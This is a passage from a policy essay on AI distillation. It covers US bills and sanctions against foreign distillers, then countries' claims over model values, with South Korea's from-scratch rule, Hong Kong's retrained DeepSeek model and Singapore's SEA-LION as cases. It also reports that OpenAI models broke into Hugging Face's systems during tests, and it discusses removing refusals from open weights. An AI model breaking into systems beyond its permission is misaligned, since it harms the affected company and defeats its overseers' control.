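If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to work with the export control agencies and determine who had distilled American models or sold access for that purpose. The assessment would have to identify any foreign government agencies that helped, estimate the number of attacks over two years and compare methods of detecting them. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with annual updates for three years. The government would also publish a list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers" but could not reveal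 a company's confidential information without its permission, so the public might learn who was on the list without seeing the main evidence.

The bill would require a committee of agencies to vote within 210 days on whether to add attackers, and companies at least half-owned by them, to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations. The President could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions programs, to freeze attackers' property in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing with it.

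The deadline for the vote falls just 30 days after the first assessment is due, yet read literally, the vote covers only attacks that occur after that assessment, so the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 might not trigger it. However, the President's power to freeze property extends to attackers named in the first assessment, and the Commerce Department could add them to the Entity List under its existing authority.

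In June, Huizenga tried to attach the measure to the House's defense bill. That version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gives the lead to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department. The House passed its defense bill in July. The distillation measure was still not law on November 15, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it. It is also not among the three export control bills that Faisal names in December, but the final defense text was not yet public, so it could still have been added.

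A milder bill would leave companies to defend their own models. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, announced the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. It would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing of open models, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. That definition could be more useful than the standards, since the companies already have strong reasons to protect their models.

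### The Entity List

Under existing law, the Commerce Department can put a distiller on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organization threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security argues that the fraudulent accounts documented in February already meet this standard for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Hansen was still calling for such listings in mid-November, which suggests the department had made none for distillation.

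The department had already added one of the accused developers, Zhipu, to the list in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military through AI. Anthropic attributed millions of exchanges to the company in mid-2026. The listing may have made it harder for Zhipu to obtain American chips, but it did not prevent the company from using Claude.

In principle, a listing could also restrict access to a model's answers. A listed company's suppliers often need a license to send it anything the export regulations cover, including technology that needs no license for other customers. If an answer from Claude counts as technology, Anthropic might need a license to send it to Zhipu. No court seems to have decided this. The legal risk would fall mainly on Anthropic, because the government can fine exporters even if they didn't know who their customer was, which could include a company deceived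 by false accounts.

Developers can also work around a listing. Just Security cites research by the risk intelligence company Kharon, which found that listed Chinese technology companies created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A rule that automatically covers subsidiaries would help, but the US government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

### Limits on Chinese models in the United States

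American restrictions on Chinese models are narrower than those on chips and mostly apply to governments. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and Taiwan and Australia imposed similar bans on government use. The US defense act signed in December 2025 directs the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. Further procurement limits, which start in 2026 and 2027, apply to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Some members of Congress asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to the list.

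It is much less clear how such rules apply to derived models. A ban on AI developed by DeepSeek plainly covers R1. Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 started from R1's weights, so an official could reasonably treat it as DeepSeek's model even though Microsoft did the last round of training. Kimi K2.5 supplied only some of Inkling's fine-tuning data, so a rule based on who developed the weights would probably not cover Inkling.

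A rule could instead require vendors to disclose every model whose answers they trained on. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that developers don't always know what went into the data and tools they use, so many vendors could not comply fully. A strict version might also exclude American models whose training data included Chinese model output from the public web.

How sanctions on a Chinese developer would affect American users of its models depends on the type of sanction. The Entity List restricts exports *to* a company, so listing Moonshot would not by itself stop Cursor from downloading Kimi's published weights. Just Security expects blocking sanctions, by contrast, to disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and to raise "hard questions" for American companies whose products rely on Chinese open-weight models.

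The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) may not allow the President to restrict model weights that anyone can download. The Act exempts the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. The exemption might also cover these weights, but nobody has tested this in court.

### Abilities, origins and values

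Nearly all of these measures regulate what a model can do or where it comes from. The main exception is the 2025 executive order on federal purchasing, described earlier, which requires language models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It applies to both American and Chinese models, including retrained versions and models distilled from them.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | What officials must establish | What it acts on |
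|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licenses | Exporters and, through them, Chinese buyers | The chip's performance and destination | Abilities |
| Rule of November 19, 2026 | Data centers and their chip suppliers | Significant computing power goes to Chinese companies | Abilities |
| Weights rule of January 2025, never enforced | Companies exporting closed weights | More than $10^{26}$ training operations | Abilities |
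| NSTM-4 | US agencies | Nothing | Abilities, though it also mentions values |
| Model Theft Act, not yet law | Foreign distillers and account resellers | Unauthorized querying to train another model | Abilities |
| Entity List | Anyone exporting US items to a listed company | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Whatever conduct led to the listing |
| Bans on DeepSeek | Government users and, in some cases, contractors | Who developed the model | Origin |
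| Federal purchasing order | Vendors selling to US agencies | Whether the model meets the two principles | Values |

Under the Model Theft Act, a Chinese developer that copied Claude's coding ability would commit the same offense whether it kept every safeguard or removed them all. The bill protects only closed models, so stripping the refusals from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS would not be an offense under the bill.

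A purchasing rule can address values more directly because officials can test the model itself. They could check MAI-DS-R1's answers about Taiwan without establishing who trained it or on what data. But the order covers only federal purchases, so a private company may still buy a model that censors, and a foreign government may prefer such a model.

### The case for sanctions

Private defenses raise the cost of distillation without giving Chinese developers much reason to stop. When Anthropic banned accounts, resellers replaced them within hours. Just Security argues that only the government can make the expected cost exceed the benefit. In simple terms, a penalty deters distillation if

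$$pF > B$$

where $B$ is what the developer gains, $F$ is what the penalty would cost it and $p$ is the chance that it is punished. Johnson quotes Harrigan's estimate that a rival can copy American progress for "5 to 10%" of the spending. If a model cost $1 billion to develop and copying cost 10 percent of that, the copier would save $900 million. With a 30 percent chance of punishment, the penalty would have to cost it more than $3 billion.

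Harrigan's figure is a politician's rough estimate, and a distilled model is not a full copy, so the real saving is probably smaller. The calculation still shows why the type of company matters. Blocking sanctions could cost Alibaba a great deal because it has investors, customers and a stock listing in the United States. A smaller developer that does most of its business in China has much less to lose.

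Just Security proposes three stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The President would then issue an order under IEEPA barring American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and would sanction the executives, engineers and resellers directly involved. If the developers continued their campaigns, the government would freeze their property and threaten foreign cloud companies that kept serving them. At each stage, it would state what a developer must do to have the measures lifted, such as ending its campaigns and dismantling the network of false accounts.

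On this view, the President's freedom to hold back is an advantage, since a threatened punishment gives a developer more reason to change its behavior than one already imposed. The threat works only if developers believe it. Just Security concedes that past US responses to Chinese intellectual property theft have often been disappointing, and seven months of discussion after NSTM-4 without a listing for distillation will not have made this threat more credible.

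Hansen and Whitesides also argue that each month China stays behind gives American companies more time to make their models safe. Hansen points to OpenAI models that broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during tests in July 2026. But those were American models in an American company's tests. A longer lead would help only if companies used the time for safety, and neither distillation bill requires them to.

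### Objections to sanctions

Attribution is the most immediate problem. Outside tests that trace a model to its teacher still make too many errors to justify a penalty on their own, so the government would rely heavily on logs from companies that compete with the accused. A large customer testing Claude on thousands of coding problems might produce traffic that looks much like distillation. Just Security, which favors sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular developer. The assessments in the Model Theft Act could fill that gap, but Just Security wants the Commerce Department to list companies without waiting for them.

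China could also retaliate, as its commerce ministry has threatened. American AI companies sell little there, so other targets would be more useful. Just Security considers limits on critical minerals the greater danger, because the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. A dispute over distillation could then harm carmakers and weapons manufacturers. Gradual escalation reduces that risk but gives developers time to find other suppliers and set up new companies.

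The Model Theft Act exempts training that a model's owner permits, and neither it nor the Entity List bans the use of published Chinese weights. But American researchers might still stop working with a listed company because they could not tell which technical conversations counted as exports. Just Security therefore recommends an exception for discussions of AI safety. Cloud providers would also have to screen customers for links to listed developers. Industry groups have objected to this burden, which would be hardest on smaller hosts of open models.

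Sanctions on a few developers would do little to limit the spread of models already released. Other Chinese companies can download Kimi or DeepSeek weights, retrain them and publish the results, and each new model may have abilities that originally came from Claude. Just Security cites an analysis that found this secondary spread hard to limit with controls on named companies.

Sanctions would not restore a safeguard that distillation had weakened. The conditions Just Security proposes for lifting sanctions concern accounts and campaigns, not how the models behave. The government could add a condition on safeguards and check compliance fairly easily, since CAISI already tests Chinese open-weight models on its own machines. But anyone who had downloaded an earlier version of a model could keep using it.

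## What distillation does to claims of sovereignty over a model's values

A state can make two claims over the values of AI models. It can claim the right to decide the values of models used on its territory, and it can claim that models derived from its own should keep its values when used abroad. Distillation makes the first claim harder to enforce and leaves very little to support the second.

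### Values at home and values abroad

China's Interim Measures enforce the territorial claim by regulating services offered to the public, whether the provider trained its own model, retrained Llama or distilled Claude. They don't apply to someone who downloads a foreign model and runs it privately.

Countries that rely on foreign models have a bigger problem, because local products can carry foreign values without anyone choosing them. Korean developers published 1,845 models on the platform Hugging Face between January and August 2026. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports that 49.3 percent had a Chinese base, 35.9 percent an American one and only 14.9 percent a Korean one. Developers built about 860 of the models on Alibaba's Qwen.

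China has some control over the AI it exports. 黃 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek與MiniMax獲批全球使用AI模型* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax approved for global use of AI models") that in October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax received state approval to offer their models worldwide. But that control mostly ends once a company publishes a model's weights, as R1 1776 showed. The United States is no better placed, since the White House memorandum on distillation has no measure to preserve a model's values.

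The two claims also conflict if every state makes them. If South Korea may decide the values of models used in South Korea, its developers must be free to retrain Qwen, and China can't insist that they keep Qwen's political constraints there. A state can more easily defend a narrower claim about safeguards. Most governments want models to refuse to help build weapons, so requiring derived models to keep those refusals would override few local choices.

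### South Korea's from-scratch rule

Governments and developers use at least three standards for calling a model's values their own. The from-scratch standard requires a country's developers to design the model and train all its weights. The last-training standard requires only that they control the final round of training, whatever model they started from. The testing standard requires only that the model's answers pass the country's own tests, whatever its history.

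South Korea's science ministry applies the from-scratch standard in a state-funded tournament to develop a national model. The tournament began with five teams in August 2025. The ministry's guidance requires a domestic team to do everything from design to pretraining and excludes fine-tuned versions of foreign models, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*.

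In January 2026, developers noticed that a model from one team, Naver Cloud, had a vision encoder much like Qwen's. A vision encoder converts images into numbers that a language model can process. The developers compared the two encoders' weights, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Identical weights have a similarity score of 1, and large sets of unrelated weights usually score near 0. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver's encoder scored 0.9951 and that the company admitted the encoder came from Alibaba.

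The ministry disqualified Naver on January 15, although its model had passed the benchmark tests. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) quotes Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung as saying that teams could use open-source components only after "completely clearing the weights" and retraining them on data they had acquired themselves. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was a minor part of the model, but it submitted this defense after the evaluation had begun. Officials said their guidelines had included examples, but Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) write in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that the government settled its rule on open-source components only after the teams had submitted their models.

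Developers accused a second team, Upstage, of borrowing from a Chinese model. The ministry let Upstage advance, although The Asia Business Daily reports that evaluators had raised concerns about it too.

The ministry objected to the origin of Naver's weights, not to the model's answers. A foreign encoder could affect those answers, for example by failing to recognize a photograph of a protest, but Naver would have been disqualified whether or not it did. The rule may still allow distillation. A team could reset its weights, train them on millions of answers from Qwen and still have a cosine similarity near 0 with Qwen's weights. It is unclear from Ryu's wording whether such answers would count as data the team had acquired itself.

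The best argument for training from scratch is that access to other developers' models can be restricted. Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, warned in August that the United States could again restrict exports of its most capable models, citing a June control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Developers can also make the licenses for open-weight models stricter with each release. Kan and colleagues note that a business earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3.

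Training from scratch may also cost less than governments expect. Kan and colleagues estimate that the startup Motif Technologies spent about $15 million on computing, including experiments, to train a model that outscored the best American open-weight models on a general index. Motif had replaced Naver in the tournament, but the ministry eliminated it in August. Reviewers reportedly worried that foreign investors could take Motif's technology abroad, so training the weights entirely in South Korea didn't settle who would control them.

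Training a model domestically doesn't guarantee that it will have the country's values. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in China, yet *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that V3 and its successor V3.1 answered an international survey of cultural values much as Americans do. Neither model came close to Chinese respondents' answers, even when asked in Chinese or told to answer as people in China would.

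The models may have picked up these attitudes from English-language text, American models' answers, or both. DeepSeek's models still follow Beijing's line on Taiwan, so a single model can combine Chinese political positions with American attitudes on other matters.

### Hong Kong's retrained DeepSeek model

Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that a country needs the right to modify and operate a model independently, and that if it has this right, it does not need to train one from scratch. This is the strongest argument for the last-training standard. Post-training sets most of a model's refusals and manner, and it costs far less than pretraining.

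Hong Kong's publicly funded AI center, HKGAI, built its model by retraining all the weights of a DeepSeek model. Yet *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a sovereign model as one that a nation or region has "independently constructed, trained, and deployed". The Hong Kong government's *Large language models developed in Hong Kong* calls HKGAI's model both "locally developed" and "based on DeepSeek technology". DeepSeek is a mainland company and Hong Kong is part of China, so whether the base is foreign depends on whether the sovereignty in question is Hong Kong's or China's.

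To add local values, the team had Hong Kong annotators correct answers to questions about values, mathematics, code and science. It trained a second model on these corrections and used it to correct many more answers. The originals and corrections then served as training data for a reward model, which scores answers. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the main model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

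where $R$ is the score for answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model. The second term penalizes the new model for departing from the original, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution to this kind of problem gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

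Suppose the original model gives an official-sounding answer 80 percent of the time and a neutral one 20 percent. If the reward model scores them equally, the split stays the same. If the neutral answer scores one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, its share rises to about 65 percent. In theory, the annotators' values replace the original model's only where the reward model has learned to score the answers differently.

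The retraining changed how the model handled politics. On 100 sensitive questions, DeepSeek-V3 refused 56 percent and HKGAI-V1 refused 13 percent. Refusals fell to zero when the team added a system that searches documents and moderates answers, so some of the local control lies outside the weights.

A developer that controls the last round of training doesn't necessarily replace the earlier values. One Japanese company's model kept most of Qwen's refusals despite further training in Japan. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes another Hong Kong model, which gained the ability to follow instructions through "chat-vector merging", a method that involves no training. A chat vector is the difference in weights between a company's chat model and its pretrained-only version. Adding it probably brings in some of that company's refusals along with the ability to follow instructions.

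HKGAI now wants to adapt mainland models for other countries. 谢 (2026), in *AI“香港仔”来了* ("The AI 'Hong Kong kid' is here"), published by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes its director describing Hong Kong as a good testing ground for aligning models with cultural values. The center has begun working with mainland companies to offer services to Southeast Asian countries. A customer there could end up with a Chinese base model that was adjusted in Hong Kong and given only a little further training by the customer.

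### Singapore's interchangeable bases

Singapore has changed the foreign base of a national model. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, says SEA-LION is one of two national language models under a S$70 million program. AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, built the third version on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and a version of the fourth on Qwen.

TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud gave technical support and that the base Qwen model had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. AI Singapore trained it further on about 100 billion tokens in English and Southeast Asian languages, less than 0.3 percent of the original amount, and then fine-tuned it on about 8 million questions and answers.

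AI Singapore controlled the last round of training but left much of the work on values to others. The model card for its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025) warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells users to do the safety alignment themselves. The tests it lists cover language skills, toxicity and cultural knowledge, but not political censorship.

Thian reports in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that by 2026 SEA-LION had versions built on Gemma, Qwen, the Swiss model Apertus and Meta's Llama. The headline about dropping Meta therefore overstates the change. AI Singapore has also released SEA-Guard, a separate model that checks for harmful content from a Southeast Asian perspective.

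With a separate filter, Singapore can change the base model without rebuilding all its safeguards, which also makes it less dependent on any one foreign developer. But a filter that screens for toxicity or self-harm will not correct a polite, one-sided account of a territorial dispute, and people who download the main model can leave the filter out.

### What a country's own tests can establish

Of the three standards, only testing examines a model's values directly. A government can test a closed foreign model as easily as a local one, and a developer can't avoid the test by hiding where the model came from. The result still depends on who writes the questions and decides what counts as a good answer.

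In HKGAI's test of 300 sensitive questions, human raters counted an answer as safe if it was ethical, neutral and compliant with mainland and Hong Kong law, and as unsafe if it was controversial, risky or harmful. An accurate answer could therefore fail for being controversial.

| Share of answers rated safe | HKGAI-V1 | Kimi | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Hong Kong issues | 79% | 53% | 10.7% |
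| Attempts to get around the model's rules | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| Ordinary safety questions | 82% | 83% | 91% |

ChatGPT did best on ordinary safety and by far the worst on Hong Kong issues, so the Hong Kong score mainly reflects political acceptability. Kimi scored lower than HKGAI-V1 on the Hong Kong questions even though the raters judged fewer of its answers unsafe, 5 percent compared with 17 percent. It gave stock refusals to another 42 percent.

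Han and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not represent the range of opinion in Hong Kong. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score a separate test of local safety norms, so they relied partly on an American model to judge whether their own met Hong Kong's standards.

A model can also pass a country's test without that country having lasting control over it. An edited Qwen given the short instruction Ko used would pass a test written in Taipei, but another operator could remove the instruction in seconds. Tests can miss relevant values too, as standard refusal tests did with Tang and Yen's student models.

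### The nationality of a derived model

Semafor asks what nationality an American model has if its developer distilled it from a Chinese model that was distilled from an American one. Under the from-scratch standard, the model is American if an American company trained its weights from the beginning, because distillation copies no weights. If the company retrained the Chinese model's weights, the result is Chinese. Under the last-training standard, it is American in both cases. Under the testing standard, it has no nationality, since the same model could pass American tests, Chinese tests, both or neither.

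| Model | Trained from scratch at home | Last training at home | Evidence from tests of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | Yes | Yes | Close to American answers on a cultural survey |
| Naver's entry (South Korea) | No, Chinese vision encoder | Yes | None reported |
| HKGAI-V1 (Hong Kong) | No, DeepSeek base | Yes | 79% safe on its developer's own test |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 (Singapore) | No, Qwen base | Yes | None reported on political censorship |
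| Inkling (United States) | Yes, with some Kimi answers in fine-tuning | Yes | Good on a censorship test, by its developer's account |
| Composer 2 (United States) | No, Kimi base | Yes | None reported |
| Conmy's Llama student (United States) | Yes, before learning from Qwen | Yes, on Qwen's answers | Denied about 35% of documented facts about China |

Every model in the table passes the last-training standard, so that standard does little to distinguish them. Conmy's student model is the clearest evidence against relying on origin alone, because it also passes the from-scratch standard but still picked up Qwen's censorship.

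A country's share of the computation doesn't show how much it shaped a model's values either. A small amount of training can have a large effect on values, as the experiment with 30 Taiwan examples showed. Fudan University cites a Cursor employee's statement that Kimi accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. Judged by computation alone, Composer 2 would be mostly American and Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 would be almost entirely Chinese.

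Which facts about a model matter depends on why someone is asking. A government worried about losing access to the model needs to know who controls the weights and under what license. A court looking for someone to hold responsible would probably start with the company that last trained or deployed it. A reader who wants an accurate account of Tiananmen needs to know how the model answers questions about it.

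### Raw material or lasting influence

Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that Chinese open-weight models are "raw materials". On this view, a buyer can remove the constraints it dislikes, and a model's national origin matters little. R1 1776 and the two Japanese models that lost Qwen's refusals support this view, as does CTGT's finding that its student model inherited no censorship.

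Lin disputes the assumption behind the comparison with steel, that a model's values are separate from its useful part. Lin recommends that developers check for shifts in values and lost abilities whenever they fine-tune a model. A company that runs these checks can reasonably treat Qwen as raw material, but one that only trains it on some local text before releasing it is passing on a finished product under a new name.

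US officials are more concerned about small slants that reach many people. If each of $m$ derived models has a slant $b$ inherited from their common base and a further slant $e_i$ from its own training, the average is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(b+e_i) = b + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i$$

If the developers' own slants are independent and point in different directions, they tend to cancel out as the number of models grows, but the inherited slant $b$ remains. A Korean user who checks one Qwen-based model against another may therefore see the same error twice. The formula overstates the problem where retraining removes the inherited slant, as it evidently did for some of the Japanese models.

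The effect of small slants on opinion is also hard to measure. If a slant changed the mind of one user in 1,000, it would change 10,000 minds on a service with 10 million users, but a study of 500 users would probably include none of them. The absence of measured harm is therefore weak evidence that there is none, but it does not support the claim that Chinese models are already shifting public opinion. Many derived models also do work such as coding, where political questions seldom come up.

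The raw-material view also applies to safeguards that its supporters may want to keep. As Semafor points out, if developers can easily remove censorship, they can also remove other guardrails. A government that counts on American developers to remove Chinese constraints can't also expect Chinese developers to keep American safeguards.

### Disclosure and shared tests

If developers had to disclose their base models, buyers would at least know what to check. In March 2026, Rakuten (2026) released a large Japanese model developed under a government-backed program. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, the company did not name the base model, but developers found "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file. This shows only that the model shares DeepSeek's design, which even South Korea's rule would allow. KOCPC, a blog highly critical of Rakuten, reports that the company later added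 a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. Neither outlet is a strong source, but the episode resembles Cursor's late admission about Kimi.

A useful rule would require developers to name the base model, any models whose answers they used in post-training, and the company that did the last round of post-training. Inspectors could check a claim about the base model by comparing weights. Distillation is harder to trace, so they would have to rely much more on the developer's word about it. Disclosure wouldn't reveal which values had survived, but a tester who learned that a Korean customer-service model began as Qwen, for example, would know to ask it about Taiwan in Chinese as well as Korean.

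Governments could share such a test even if they disagree about the right answers. They would agree on the questions, languages and procedure, publish every answer, and let each country set its own pass mark. Smaller countries would avoid the cost of writing their own test, and developers could not choose only questions their models do well on.

Open-ended questions would test a model's values better than multiple-choice ones, especially in matched pairs like CTGT's. HKGAI-V1 scored above 0.92 on a multiple-choice test of agreement with national values for each of China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany. When it wrote its own answers, its scores for China and Britain fell to about 0.51. A multiple-choice test on which one model agrees with five countries at once can't show whose values it would express in conversation.

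Publishing the answers would also separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. Hong Kong and American raters might grade the same account of the 1989 crackdown differently, but readers could check whether the account was accurate.
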